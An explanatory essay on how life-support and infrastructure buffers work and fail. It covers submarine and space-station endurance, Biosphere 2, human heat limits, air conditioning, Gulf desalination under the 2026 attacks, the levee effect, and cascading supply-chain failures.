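The British submarine HMS Vengeance returned to Scotland on 15 November 2026 after 217 days submerged with a crew of about 140, a record for a British deterrent patrol, according to *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* (Altman and Newdick, 2026). Media reports cited in Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025) suggest that the food stores on boats of this class were designed for patrols of three or four months. A 120-day store would last 217 days only if everyone ate about 55% of the planned ration, so the crew presumably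 packed extra food, ate less or took on supplies during the patrol.

EurAsian Times' *‘Serious Loss Of Life’ Feared By Medics* relays a report in the Sun that a boat of the same class ran short of food on an earlier six-month patrol, after a planned resupply at sea never came. Medics reportedly feared that exhausted sailors would make fatal mistakes. The story is second-hand, but it fits the published design, under which the crew would have had air, water and power for much longer than food.

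### The International Space Station

The space station has no ocean to draw on, so its engineers have to recycle. Their systems recycle almost all of the water, only some of the oxygen, and none of the food.

| Need | Nuclear submarine | Space station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxygen | Splits distilled seawater | Splits recycled water |
| Carbon dioxide | Discharges it into the sea | Vents it, or recovers up to half its oxygen |
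| Water | Distils seawater | Recovers 98% |
| Food | Carries it from port | Receives it by cargo ship |
| Spares | Carries some; the rest are in port | Keeps a few; the rest come by cargo ship |

The water system collects urine, sweat and moisture from breath. NASA reports that a device for drying the brine left from urine raised total recovery from 93–94% to 98%. How long a supply lasts depends on the share of water the system loses, which fell from 6–7% to 2%. Without recycling, seven people each using 3.8 litres a day for drinking and washing would empty a 1,000-litre tank in 38 days. At 93.5% recovery the tank would last about 19 months, and at 98% about five years.

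Five years is far too generous, because the station also splits water to make oxygen, at close to a litre per person per day. Including that, and ignoring the moisture that arrives in food, the tank would last less than five months. How long the water lasts therefore depends heavily on how much oxygen the station can recover from exhaled carbon dioxide. The method used so far is the *Sabatier reaction*, which combines carbon dioxide with hydrogen:

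CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

The water goes back to be split again. But people breathe out roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they use, and making that oxygen from water releases only two molecules of hydrogen. The reaction needs four for each molecule of carbon dioxide, so it can treat only half of what people breathe out. Some of the hydrogen is lost as methane (CH₄), and NASA is looking for ways to recover it. *Reliable and Efficient Electrochemical Recovery of O2 from Metabolic CO2* gives the present limit on oxygen recovery as 50% and the target for long missions as at least 75%. The station's actual rate can be lower. In *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS*, Chen, Reuland and colleagues (2025) say the carbon dioxide goes to a Sabatier unit "if present" and otherwise out into space.

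Spare parts are probably a tighter limit than water. Chen and colleagues, who manage these systems for NASA, write that the crew mainly deals with broken components by replacing them. The station keeps one spare cabin fan, one spare water separator, and two spares for a type of cooling fan installed in 35 places. It has no spare heat exchanger for the cabin air because the part is too big to store, but heat exchangers fail slowly enough for people on the ground to launch a replacement in time. This approach is sensible for a station that cargo ships visit every few months, but it depends on people on Earth still being able to build and launch the parts.

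One failure can also disable other equipment. If the cabin air unit in the Node 3 module stops, the crew has to switch off the carbon dioxide remover there because it has no other direct source of airflow. They would then rely on the remover in another module or, for a short time, on chemical canisters and a portable fan.

### Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona, was an attempt to close the food loop as well. It held about 200,000 cubic metres of air, a farm, and small versions of several wild ecosystems, including a rainforest and an ocean. In September 1991 eight people went in for two years, intending to eat what they grew and breathe air that the plants renewed. Less than 10% of the air leaked out each year. Sunlight came in through the glass, and electricity for pumps and cooling came from outside.

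The crew grew most of their food, but over the first 16 months oxygen fell from the normal 20.9% of the air to about 14%, an average drop of 140 parts per million a day. At the habitat's altitude, this was like living some 4,000 metres up a mountain. The total loss was roughly 16 tonnes of oxygen, about five times what eight people would breathe in that time.

*Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (1993), a message apparently written by a crew member near the end of those 16 months, calls the missing oxygen one of the project's biggest mysteries. If soil microbes had used it up, they should have left a matching amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but the instruments found far too little. The geochemist Jeffrey Severinghaus and colleagues later found the missing carbon in the concrete. Microbes in the very rich farm soil had been turning oxygen into carbon dioxide faster than the plants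 could reverse it, and the bare concrete walls had absorbed much of the carbon dioxide and turned it into calcium carbonate. By then the managers had already pumped in oxygen from outside.

A leakier building might have hidden the problem, because fresh air would have replaced the oxygen as it disappeared. Earth's atmosphere protects people in the same way, because it holds so much oxygen that a farm with badly balanced soil doesn't affect anyone's breathing.

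### Why replacing more usually shortens endurance

A wetsuit only keeps a diver warm, needs no supplies and may last for years. Scuba equipment also provides air, which lasts half an hour at 30 metres. A space station provides nearly everything its crew needs, but it depends on regular cargo flights and a long list of parts.

The number of parts matters even when each one is reliable. If a habitat has 50 essential parts, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month, the chance that all of them survive six months without spares is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A device with only one of these parts would have a 94% chance. Carrying one spare for every part would raise the habitat's chance to more than 90%, but the crew would have to store 50 spares, know how to fit them, and restock the ones they used.

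A rebreather is more complicated than an ordinary scuba set but lasts much longer because it wastes less gas. A nuclear submarine replaces almost as much of what the natural environment provides as the space station does, yet it can run for months without deliveries. It takes water and oxygen from the sea and carries a very large store of energy in its reactor. This endurance is why some writers have suggested submarines as places to outlast a catastrophe.

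Even so, submarines need dockyards for maintenance. HMS Vengeance returned from patrol with rust, a thick coat of algae and many of its sound-absorbing tiles missing. Altman and Newdick also relay a report that the patrol ran at least a week over because the boat sent to relieve it developed a problem and had to return to base for help.

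## Air conditioning and desalination

Persian Gulf cities depend on machines for water and tolerable air almost as much as a nuclear submarine does. Few of their millions of residents could stay through a summer without electricity.

### Why heat is harder to keep out than cold

Insulation slows heat flow in both directions. This helps in the cold, but in hot weather the body has to shed the 100 watts of heat it produces at rest. Skin is at about 35 °C, so when the air is hotter than that, the body also absorbs heat from it. No garment can move that heat back out, because moving heat from a cooler place to a warmer one takes energy. A loose robe blocks sunlight, and a vest full of ice cools the wearer until the ice melts.

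The body cools itself by sweating. A resting adult could shed all 100 watts of body heat by evaporating 0.15 litres of sweat an hour. At 45 °C in the shade, a lightly dressed person also absorbs roughly 140 watts from the surroundings and has to evaporate about 0.36 litres an hour. If it stayed that hot day and night, this would come to more than 8 litres a day. People who lose air conditioning in such heat therefore need much more drinking water.

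Sweat evaporates slowly in humid air. Meteorologists express the combined effect of heat and humidity as the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. This is the lowest temperature to which evaporation alone can cool a surface. It equals the air temperature when the air is saturated and is lower when the air is drier. Air has a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C at, for example, 35 °C and 100% humidity, 40 °C and about 72%, or 45 °C and about 52%.

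### How much heat people can stand

In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010), Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that nobody could survive long at a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C. The body's core is about 37 °C, and the skin has to stay a couple of degrees cooler to carry heat outwards. If evaporation can't cool the skin below 35 °C, the core warms until the person dies. This applies even to someone naked, soaking wet, in the shade and standing in front of a large fan. Sherwood and Huber estimated that some places would start to pass the limit with about 7 °C of global warming, and that most of the land where people now live would pass it with 11–12 °C.

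Because the calculation assumes such favourable conditions, real people should overheat at lower wet-bulb temperatures, and laboratory work has confirmed this. For *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold*, Daniel Vecellio and colleagues (2022) put healthy young adults in a heated chamber and had them do light exercise equivalent to everyday chores. They gradually raised the heat or humidity until each person's core temperature stopped levelling off and began to climb. In humid air at 36–40 °C, this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C. In hotter, drier air it happened at lower wet-bulb temperatures, because the volunteers could not sweat fast enough to offset the heat they absorbed.

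Those tests lasted only a few hours, so it was unclear whether the limits they found would hold for a whole day. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Robert Meade and colleagues (2025) estimated the limits of 12 volunteers in the same way, then brought them back for up to nine hours in conditions just beyond those limits, around 42 °C and 57% humidity (a wet-bulb temperature of about 34 °C). The volunteers' core temperatures kept rising, and many could not finish.

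A single wet-bulb temperature is therefore a poor guide, since the limit depends on how dry the air is and on people's activity and age. Jennifer Vanos and colleagues calculated in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (2023) that six hours of exposure could be fatal at wet-bulb temperatures of 25.8–34.1 °C for young adults and 21.9–33.7 °C for older ones, with the lowest values in very dry heat.

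The chamber experiments measure when the body loses control of its temperature, which can happen many hours before death. People who cross that point in the afternoon can recover if the night is cool or they can reach a cold room. Tom Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality impacts of the most extreme heat events*, estimated that at 2 °C of warming, about 6% of the world's land would at times be too hot for younger adults to keep a steady core temperature, and about 35% would at times be too hot for people over 60 to do so. This heat would be dangerous for anyone without cooling in the affected places, but it wouldn't threaten the species, because most of the land would remain tolerable for younger adults.

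### What air conditioning does

An air conditioner moves heat from a cool room to hotter air outside. Liquid refrigerant evaporates in an indoor coil and absorbs heat from the room. A compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the outdoor air, and the vapour then releases its heat through an outdoor coil and condenses. The liquid expands through a valve and returns to the indoor coil. One unit of electricity typically moves about three units of heat. The cold indoor coil also removes moisture from the air, which lowers the room's wet-bulb temperature further.

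An air conditioner stores no cooling, so after a power failure the rooms stay cool only until the building warms up. Suppose a flat starts at 24 °C, the air outside averages 38 °C over day and night, and the gap halves each day, as in the earlier example of a house in winter. The rooms reach 31 °C after one day and 34.5 °C after two, or sooner if the sun shines in. The occupants soon run out of clothing to remove, whereas in a cold house they could add more blankets.

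Some buildings stay cooler than others without power. Thick walls and shaded courtyards lower the peak afternoon temperature, and a few metres underground the temperature stays close to the yearly average, which in Kuwait is around 27 °C. These methods were used in hot countries for thousands of years, but they are of little use on the upper floors of a glass tower.

The best evidence on how many lives air conditioning saves comes from the United States. In *Adapting to Climate Change*, Alan Barreca and colleagues (2016) used death records from 1900 to 2004 to compare deaths in the same state and calendar month between years with more and fewer hot days. The number of extra deaths caused by a day averaging above 27 °C fell by 75% over the century, with nearly all of the decline coming after 1960. The researchers estimated that this saved about 20,000 lives a year. They tested whether household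 electricity or access to doctors could explain the decline, and concluded that home air conditioning accounted for essentially all of it.

Heat deaths fell as air conditioning spread through American homes, which suggests that it saved lives. But households did not get air conditioners at random, so something else that spread at the same time might explain part of the fall. If air conditioning stopped working, more than 20,000 extra people a year might die, because many more Americans now live in hot places, often in buildings designed to rely on it.

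### When the power fails in a heat wave

*How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Brian Stone and colleagues, 2023) estimates what would happen if Atlanta, Detroit or Phoenix lost power during a severe heat wave. The researchers simulated the weather of past heat waves and the temperatures inside homes, then estimated each group of residents' hourly exposure to heat as they moved between indoors and outdoors. In the blackout scenario, the whole city loses power for two days and gets it back gradually over the next three.

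The blackout more than doubled the estimated rate of heat deaths in all three cities. In Atlanta, about 3% of residents would need medical attention. In Phoenix, more than half of residents, about 800,000 people, would need it, and nearly 13,000 would die, or around 800 for every 100,000 residents. The 2021 Texas blackout, which happened in freezing weather, killed between 2 and 18 of every 100,000 people who lost power.

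The Phoenix figure applies known links between temperature and death to indoor conditions that very few people have experienced, so it could be far too high or far too low. The city would presumably get buses, ice and generators from places that still had power, which should lower the toll, but no hospital system could treat 800,000 people in five days.

Real blackouts have killed far fewer people. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the power failure of August 2003 caused about 90 extra deaths in New York, roughly one per 100,000 residents. But that blackout lasted little more than a day, in warm but not extreme weather. In September 2017 a hurricane disabled the air conditioning at a nursing home in Hollywood, Florida, and 12 residents died, even though a working hospital was nearby. The danger seems to rise very steeply with the heat, the length of the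 blackout and the age of the people affected, all of which were relatively low in New York.

### Making fresh water from the sea

Desalination plants remove salt from seawater in two main ways. *Thermal desalination* heats the water to make steam, which leaves the salt behind, and condenses the steam into fresh water. In *reverse osmosis*, pumps push seawater against membranes that let water through but hold back nearly all the salt. Water naturally tends to flow towards the salty side, so the pumps have to overcome this pressure, which is about 30 bar in the Gulf. They usually run at around 60 bar.

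A modern reverse-osmosis plant uses 3–4 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each cubic metre of fresh water. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours, producing the roughly 470 litres that Kuwait supplies per resident each day would take about 1.6 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a bedroom air conditioner for perhaps an hour and a half. Thermal plants need much more energy, but they can use waste heat from a neighbouring power station. According to *Could Iran Disrupt the Gulf Countries’ Desalinated Water Supplies?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, about three-quarters of the desalination plants in the Gulf Arab states are combined with power stations. This saves fuel, but it means an attack on the power station can also cut off the water supply.

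A plant also needs clean seawater. Oil and living things can foul the intake pipes and ruin the membranes. In 2008–2009 a large algal bloom shut several plants in Oman and the United Arab Emirates for up to two months. CSIS notes that reverse-osmosis plants may be more vulnerable to such contamination than the thermal plants common in the 1990s. Water passes through the plant in a fixed sequence, so damage to the high-pressure pumps or the membrane building can stop all production and may take weeks to repair.

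Membranes last for years in normal use, so a plant cut off from its suppliers would usually run short of something else first, such as electricity, filters or cleaning chemicals.

### How long the Gulf's water would last

The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council have about 62 million people and no permanent river large enough to supply a city. According to CSIS, the share of their drinking water that comes from desalination ranges from 42% in the Emirates to 99% in Qatar. The Emirati figure seems too low, because CSIS also attributes 52.1% of the country's total water demand to desalination, and Dubai and Abu Dhabi depend on it heavily.

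Arab Center Washington DC's *War on Iran* divides each state's reported water storage by its normal use to estimate how long the stored water would last. The table combines these reserves with CSIS's figures for renewable water, converted to litres per person per day. Average use across the six states is about 560 litres.

| State | Drinking water from desalination | Reserve at normal use | Renewable fresh water per person per day |
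| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qatar | 99% | 7–10 days | 55 litres |
| Bahrain | Over 90% | 4 days | 205 litres |
| Kuwait | 90% | 10–15 days | 11 litres |
| Oman | 86% | No estimate; has aquifers and a coast outside the Gulf | 811 litres |
| Saudi Arabia | 70% | 5–6 days in the provinces that depend on the Gulf | 205 litres |
| United Arab Emirates | 42% | About 2 days | 41 litres |

The Kuwaiti estimate is probably too generous. Arab Center Washington DC bases it on 4,186 million gallons of storage in 2024. The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait boosts strategic water reserves to 96% ahead of peak summer demand* gives summer use of 504 to 533 million gallons a day, so full tanks would last only about eight days. The tanks aren't always full. The Times Kuwait's *Electricity Ministry boosts water reserves, reviews employee shift system* reports a reserve of 2,493 million gallons when people were using about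 442 million a day, which is less than six days' supply. In April 2026 Kuwait announced six more underground reservoirs of 100 million gallons each, according to TradeArabia's *Kuwait plans to build six underground water reservoirs* (2026). Together they would add little more than one day's supply.

Qatar's prime minister once said the country would run out of water in three days after a nuclear accident in the Gulf, while officials said in March 2026 that reserves would last four months. Much of this disagreement may come from different assumptions about rationing. Qatar's reported storage of 2,417 million gallons is roughly 3,700 litres for each of its three million or so people. Over four months, that would give each person about 30 litres a day, enough to drink, cook and wash a little. *Qatar achieves 35% water reserve surplus* (Ataullah, 2026) describes a "35 percent strategic reserve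 surplus", but this is the amount by which the country's plants could exceed daily demand, not stored water. It would let Qatar lose about a quarter of its production capacity without a shortage, but would not help if all the plants stopped.

Rationing makes water last so much longer because people in the Gulf normally use far more than they need to survive. In emergencies, aid agencies aim to supply each person with at least 15 litres a day. Making that much by reverse osmosis for Kuwait's roughly five million people would take about 11 megawatts. MEED's *Warming erodes Kuwait’s power and water reserves* puts the country's generating capacity at 18,250 megawatts, more than a thousand times as much. Saudi Arabia has a mobile desalination plant that can make 50,000 cubic metres a day, according to Al Majalla's *The Gulf’s race for water security*. That would supply more than three million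 people with 15 litres each, provided they could collect it.

Keeping people alive on desalinated water is therefore much easier than keeping a Gulf city running normally. Its hospitals, sewers and cooling systems need far more than 15 litres per person, and so would people sweating in flats without air conditioning.

Heat also strains both systems at once. MEED describes a summer when Kuwait expected to have only about 8% of its generating capacity to spare at peak demand. On one 50 °C day, people used 29 million gallons more water than the plants produced, and the utility had to draw on the reserve.

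### The attacks of 2026

In 1983, American intelligence analysts wrote in a secret assessment that losing desalination could harm most Arab countries more than losing any other industry or commodity (quoted in Gleick (2026), *Desalination, water, and war*). In 1991, Iraqi forces destroyed most of Kuwait's desalination capacity and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf. After the war, Kuwait could supply water to households on only four days a week and relied on deliveries by ship and truck.

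The war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran tested these systems again. In its first days, missiles or falling debris damaged combined power and water plants at Fujairah in the Emirates and Doha West in Kuwait, but both kept working.

The first desalination plant that an attack reportedly put out of action was on Qeshm, an Iranian island in the Strait of Hormuz. On 7 March, Iran's foreign minister accused the United States of bombing the plant and cutting the water supply to 30 villages. The United States and Israel both denied it. At the end of March, Iranian officials said the plant was completely out of service and could not be repaired in the short term, according to Ahram Online's *US-Israeli strikes put Iran desalination plant on Qeshm island out of service* (2026). Arab Center Washington DC reports that it was still out of service a month after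 the strike.

On 8 March, Bahrain said an Iranian drone had damaged one of its desalination plants without interrupting the supply. At the end of March, an attack in Kuwait damaged a service building at a power and desalination plant and killed an Indian worker (The National, 2026). Another attack followed on 3 April, according to Argus Media's *Iranian drone hits Kuwaiti power and desalination plant* (2026). Iran denied attacking desalination plants in Bahrain and Kuwait and blamed Israel.

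Drones also struck two Kuwaiti plants in one of the April attacks, putting two generating units out of service. The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait keeps ‘lights on’ after attack hits power and desalination plants* quotes the electricity and water ministry as saying that electricity and water supplies did not stop.

An interim deal to end the war took effect on 18 June, according to *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (The Straits Times, 2026), but it soon broke down. *Iranian strike damages a Kuwait desalination plant* (Hammerschlag, 2026) reported that Iranian strikes on 17 July damaged many of the generating units at a Kuwaiti power and desalination plant. The next day, a strike set fire to a desalination plant and forced several more units offline. Iranian state television reported American strikes that same day on a power and desalination plant in the southern province of Hormozgan,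 according to *Desalination plants, a vital source of Mideast drinking water, come under attack* (Gambrell and Ezzidin, 2026). *Kuwait says Iran hit several power, water plants on Monday* (Naharnet, 2026) reported that by 20 July Kuwait had counted four consecutive days of attacks on its power and water plants.

The July attacks were more dangerous than those in spring because temperatures in Kuwait were above 45 °C and the country needed nearly all its generators. The ministry asked people to use less electricity between 11:00 and 17:00 and disconnected damaged units for repair. MEES, a newsletter on Middle Eastern energy, reported after the first two days that there had been few power cuts.

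### Did the taps run dry?

These reports describe attacks cutting off water only in the 30 villages around Qeshm, and the claim about those villages comes from Iran's government. Writing in the first months of the war, CSIS and Arab Center Washington DC found no major disruption to water supplies in the Gulf Arab states.

Most of the evidence comes from ministries that had reasons to play down the damage. In Scientific American's *War in Iran spotlights the risk to drinking water for millions*, the historian Chris Low says that these governments are secretive and don't always give details of damage. Officials can conceal a wrecked pump, but it would be much harder to hide a city going without water for several days, because residents could report it from their phones. Large cities probably kept their supply, though there may have been local or brief failures that nobody outside reported.

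Kuwait has eight major power stations along its coast, most with desalination units, so when two were damaged it could rely on the others, which kept running. It also had water in reserve. Ghanem (2026) reported that Kuwait was already using stored water to cover small shortfalls during scheduled maintenance in March.

Arab Times' *Kuwait on toes 24/7 to fix debris-hit electricity lines* (2026) records the damage to overhead power lines from falling drone debris, and its repair. By 4 March, crews had restored five of nine damaged lines. When debris brought down six more on 12 March and blacked out some areas, crews had three working two days later, five by the third day and all six by 20 March. The article reads much like a press release, but it gives specific dates and includes outages that the ministry might have preferred to leave out.

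A power line is fairly easy to repair, since it has standard parts and crews can reach it by truck. The Qeshm plant may be a better example of what happens when an attack destroys essential equipment and no other plant can take over. Kuwait's recovery in 1991 took weeks or months, even with bottled water from as far away as Turkey and generators from Europe and the United States.

These cases show that desalination systems can withstand repeated damage when plants share the load and crews have tools, fuel and replacement parts. But the attackers in 2026 hit a few plants at a time, and the rest of the world could still make pumps and membranes, even though fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The war is therefore little guide to how long the plants would run if every supplier failed too. There was also no oil spill large enough to close many intakes. CSIS thinks such a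 spill could cripple the water systems of whole cities for hundreds of miles around.

The danger had not passed by late 2026. The peace agreement had expired by 20 August (MacCammon, 2026, *The Iran peace deal expires*). In mid-November, Bahrain and Kuwait said they were intercepting new Iranian attacks, though the targets Iran named were military (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Gulf nations attacked after US strikes Iranian island*). In early December, the United States was still blockading Iranian shipping, and Iran claimed that tankers were hitting mines in the Strait of Hormuz (CBS News, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*).

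In *A Security Lens for Gulf Water Policy*, Naser Alsayed, a specialist in the subject, argues that governments should build more, smaller plants and connect their networks, so that Saudi plants on the Red Sea could help if those on the Gulf stopped. He says the Red Sea plants are less exposed to attacks from Iran. That is true, but he also mentions missile and drone attacks in late July on oil facilities at Yanbu, on the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, carried out those attacks. Having plants on both coasts makes it less likely that all of them will stop at once, but those on the Red Sea could also be attacked.

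### The levee effect

A buffer that works well changes where people live. The geographer Gilbert White described this in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), a study of American rivers. A levee, a bank that keeps a river off its floodplain, stops the small floods. People then build homes and factories on land that looks safe, so a flood big enough to overtop the levee destroys much more. Researchers call this the *levee effect*.

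Suppose 1,000 people live beside a river that floods every ten years and kills 1% of them each time. That is 10 deaths per flood, or one a year on average. The town then builds a levee that stops all but one flood every 200 years, and its population grows to 10,000. If the rare flood also kills 1%, it kills 100 people, or one every two years on average. The average toll has halved and each resident is 20 times safer, but the worst flood is ten times as deadly.

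Moving there was reasonable for each new resident. The levee has made things worse only if the main concern is the largest disaster, as it is for people who study global catastrophes.

New Orleans is the best-known real case. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965 the federal government built stronger flood defences, and housing spread across low ground behind them. When the defences failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 80% of the city flooded. Raymond Burby's *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) argues that federal protection encouraged much of that building.

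Showing that levees cause growth in general is harder, because engineers tend to build them where towns are already growing. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding et al., 2023) compared American floodplains with the counties around them. After levees went in, construction sped up more in the floodplains than in the surrounding counties, as the levee effect predicts. The effect has weakened in recent decades, so it isn't inevitable, and better flood maps or building rules may prevent it.

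The evidence for air conditioning is weaker. Phoenix grew from about 107,000 people in 1950 to 1.6 million in 2020, and it's hard to imagine that happening without cooling. But Edward Glaeser and Kristina Tobio's *The Rise of the Sunbelt* (2008) attributes the growth of the warmer American states mainly to rising productivity before 1980 and plentiful new housing afterwards. Air conditioning may have let people move to these states without being their reason for moving. Their reason makes little difference to the size of a possible disaster, since a blackout in Phoenix would endanger the same 1.6 million people.

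Desalination has allowed the Gulf to support the population that oil attracted. Yearly production of desalinated water in the six Gulf states rose from 1.4 billion cubic metres in 1990 to 5.9 billion in 2022. Kuwait has only 11 litres of renewable water per person per day. If all of it could be collected, it might keep most of the present residents alive, but would leave nothing for farming or industry. Arab Center Washington DC expects that a severe shortage would force evacuations within days, especially from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Evacuation could save most people after a regional disaster, when there are still roads, fuel and somewhere with water to receive them.

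## How failures spread through supply chains

Evacuating a city takes fuel, roads, vehicles and working telephones, and a shortage of any one of them can stop it. Most of the buffers described so far also need many things at once, each with its own supply chain.

### Systems that need every part

The earlier example of a habitat with 50 essential parts follows a general formula. If a system needs all its parts, part i fails with probability Fᵢ over some period, and the parts fail independently, the chance that the system fails is:

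1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)(1 − F₃)… = 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

If 100 parts each fail independently 0.1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 such parts, it is 63%.

Backups make a system much more reliable if they fail independently. If each of the 100 parts has an identical spare, both copies of a part fail together only once in a million times. The whole system then fails about 0.01% of the time, so doubling the number of parts makes failure almost a thousand times less likely.

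That calculation is usually far too optimistic because of *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several parts at once. Suppose that one in ten failures has a cause that also disables the spare, such as a flood or a bad batch of components. Each pair then fails about 0.01% of the time and the whole system about 1% of the time, a hundred times more often than if the spares failed independently. Adding a third copy of every part would barely change this, since the same flood would ruin all three.

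Shared causes of failure can be hard to see from outside. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* describes how car makers bought metallic paint from several suppliers to protect themselves. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, they discovered that all those suppliers bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut. The paper also cites research on consumer goods, healthcare and manufacturing firms, which found that 12–13% of their direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further back. Even separate factories may share a weakness if they use the same method. Spectre, a family of security flaws, affected processors from competing makers because the processors all used the same technique to run faster.

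### Loops between essential services

The formula treats a system as a list of parts, but essential services also depend on one another in circles.

| Service | What it needs from the others | Usual stopgap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Gas or other fuel, cooling water, data links for controlling the grid | Fuel stored at some plants |
| Fuel | Electricity for refineries, many pipelines and filling-station pumps | Tanks, a few generators |
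| Water | Electricity for pumps, treatment chemicals that arrive by lorry | Reservoirs, generators |
| Telecommunications | Electricity, diesel for generators | Batteries, often for only a few hours |
| Payments | Electricity, telecommunications | Cash |

In a long blackout, phone masts stop working when their batteries run down. Repair crews then find it harder to coordinate, and grid controllers may be unable to monitor distant substations. Filling stations cannot pump diesel without electricity, so the backup generators at telephone exchanges and waterworks eventually run out of fuel. A smaller feedback loop occurred in the Texas blackout of 2021, when power cuts stopped some of the gas facilities that supplied the power stations. Failures can also start outside the grid. In July 2022, a network failure at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, stopped debit-card payments across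 much of Canada even though the power was still on.

Simple arithmetic shows how much a loop can add. Suppose an accident removes a share L of a system's capacity, and each round of losses causes a further round f times as large:

total loss = L + fL + f²L + … = L ÷ (1 − f)

If the accident removes 10% and f is 0.5, the total loss is 20%. At 0.8 it is 50%, and at 0.9 the whole system goes down. A slightly more tightly connected system can therefore lose twice as much from the same accident. Batteries and fuel tanks help by delaying each round of failures. If crews finish the repair before the batteries run out, the next round does not happen.

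In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues found that such systems can also fail abruptly. They modelled two networks, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it, in which every point in one network needs a partner in the other. The model works as follows:

1. Remove some points at random from the first network.
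2. Remove their partners in the second.
3. In each network, remove any points that have lost their connection to the largest surviving cluster, along with their partners.
4. Repeat until nothing more fails.

In a single random network with an average of four links per point, the largest connected cluster shrinks gradually as points are removed and disappears when about 75% are gone. With two interdependent networks of this kind, removing about 39% is enough to destroy both. At that threshold, the share of points still working drops abruptly from about 31% to almost zero, so operators watching the damage grow would get little warning.

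The model is harsher than reality in some ways, because every point depends completely on its partner, none has a battery and nothing is repaired. Later work by the same group found that if enough points can manage without a partner, the collapse becomes gradual again. The model is good evidence that abrupt failure is possible, but it cannot show how close any real grid is to the threshold.

### The fragile world hypothesis

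Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that technological progress may make such failures larger. He builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones both help and harm, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Manheim suggests that civilisation could fall even without a black ball as white and grey ones accumulate, because new technologies build on older ones and people come to depend on a growing number of things that all have to work.

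His *fragile world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

He illustrates it with farms. A traditional family farm needed people to run it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the farm, but the list was short and many of the other inputs had substitutes. A farmer whose horse died could often borrow one, because the neighbours had probably not lost theirs at the same time.

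A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, specialised chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, a maize grower might lose control of the irrigation, and a dairy farmer might not know how much feed was in stock. Their neighbours could have the same problems, since they may well use the same servers. Many farms no longer have the equipment or workers they would need to go back to older methods. *Fragility in human progress* (2025), an opinion article, similarly compares a 1973 Jeep, whose clutch pedal an owner could mend with simple tools, with a 2024 model, which needs the exact replacement part.

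The comparison makes the old farms look slightly safer than they were. Drought or cattle disease could ruin a whole district at once, and where transport was poor, people starved while there was grain a few hundred kilometres away. Modern farming has replaced frequent local failures with rarer ones that could be much more widespread. Manheim himself thinks the danger from farm technology is probably not yet critical.

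The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim says that it fails if any of them is false.

| Assumption | What would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| In at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, new technology keeps adding efficiency at the cost of resilience | New technology that favours robustness in all critical systems, as fault-tolerant computing arguably does in its own field |
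| Economic growth keeps absorbing people's effort, leaving little to spare for resilience | Such abundance that robustness becomes cheap, without fiercer competition using up the surplus |
| Fragility stays hard to spot, so some failures come as a surprise | Methods that make failures easy to foresee, so that engineers can add the right backup for each one |

A worldwide collapse would require three conditions besides fragile individual systems. People would have to be unable to return to simpler methods. Failures would have to be rare enough that systems became too complicated to replace before a failure occurred. The failures would also have to spread from system to system or share a cause.

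Manheim expects companies to spend too little on preventing failures that spread, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a parts maker worth £10 million could cost its customers £1 billion by failing, it still has little reason to spend more than £10 million on avoiding failure. Moderate spending may even make the worst case worse, because it prevents small breakdowns that would have exposed a weakness. That gives people time to build more that depends on the weak part, much as a levee encourages building on a floodplain.

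The word "indefinitely" makes the hypothesis sound stronger than it is, because any constant risk becomes a near certainty over a long enough time. A 0.1% yearly chance of collapse, for example, becomes a 63% chance over a thousand years. Manheim's distinctive claim is that the risk should rise, which he supports with a plausible mechanism and several good examples but no measurements. The first assumption is also hard to refute, since it would hold if even one critical system became more fragile. Solar panels and batteries are a partial counterexample for electricity because they can run for years without fuel, although replacing them still takes a factory.

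### Why links absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, place this kind of fragility in a wider framework. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills roughly a tenth of humanity or more. The risk of one depends on *hazards*, such as wars or eruptions, and on *vulnerability*, the features of a society that determine how much harm a hazard does. *Amplification* occurs when the damage grows beyond the hazard's direct effects. For instance, a nuclear war might kill more people through a colder climate and lost harvests than through the explosions. They also include *latent risk*, which does no harm until the world has changed, for example after a catastrophe.

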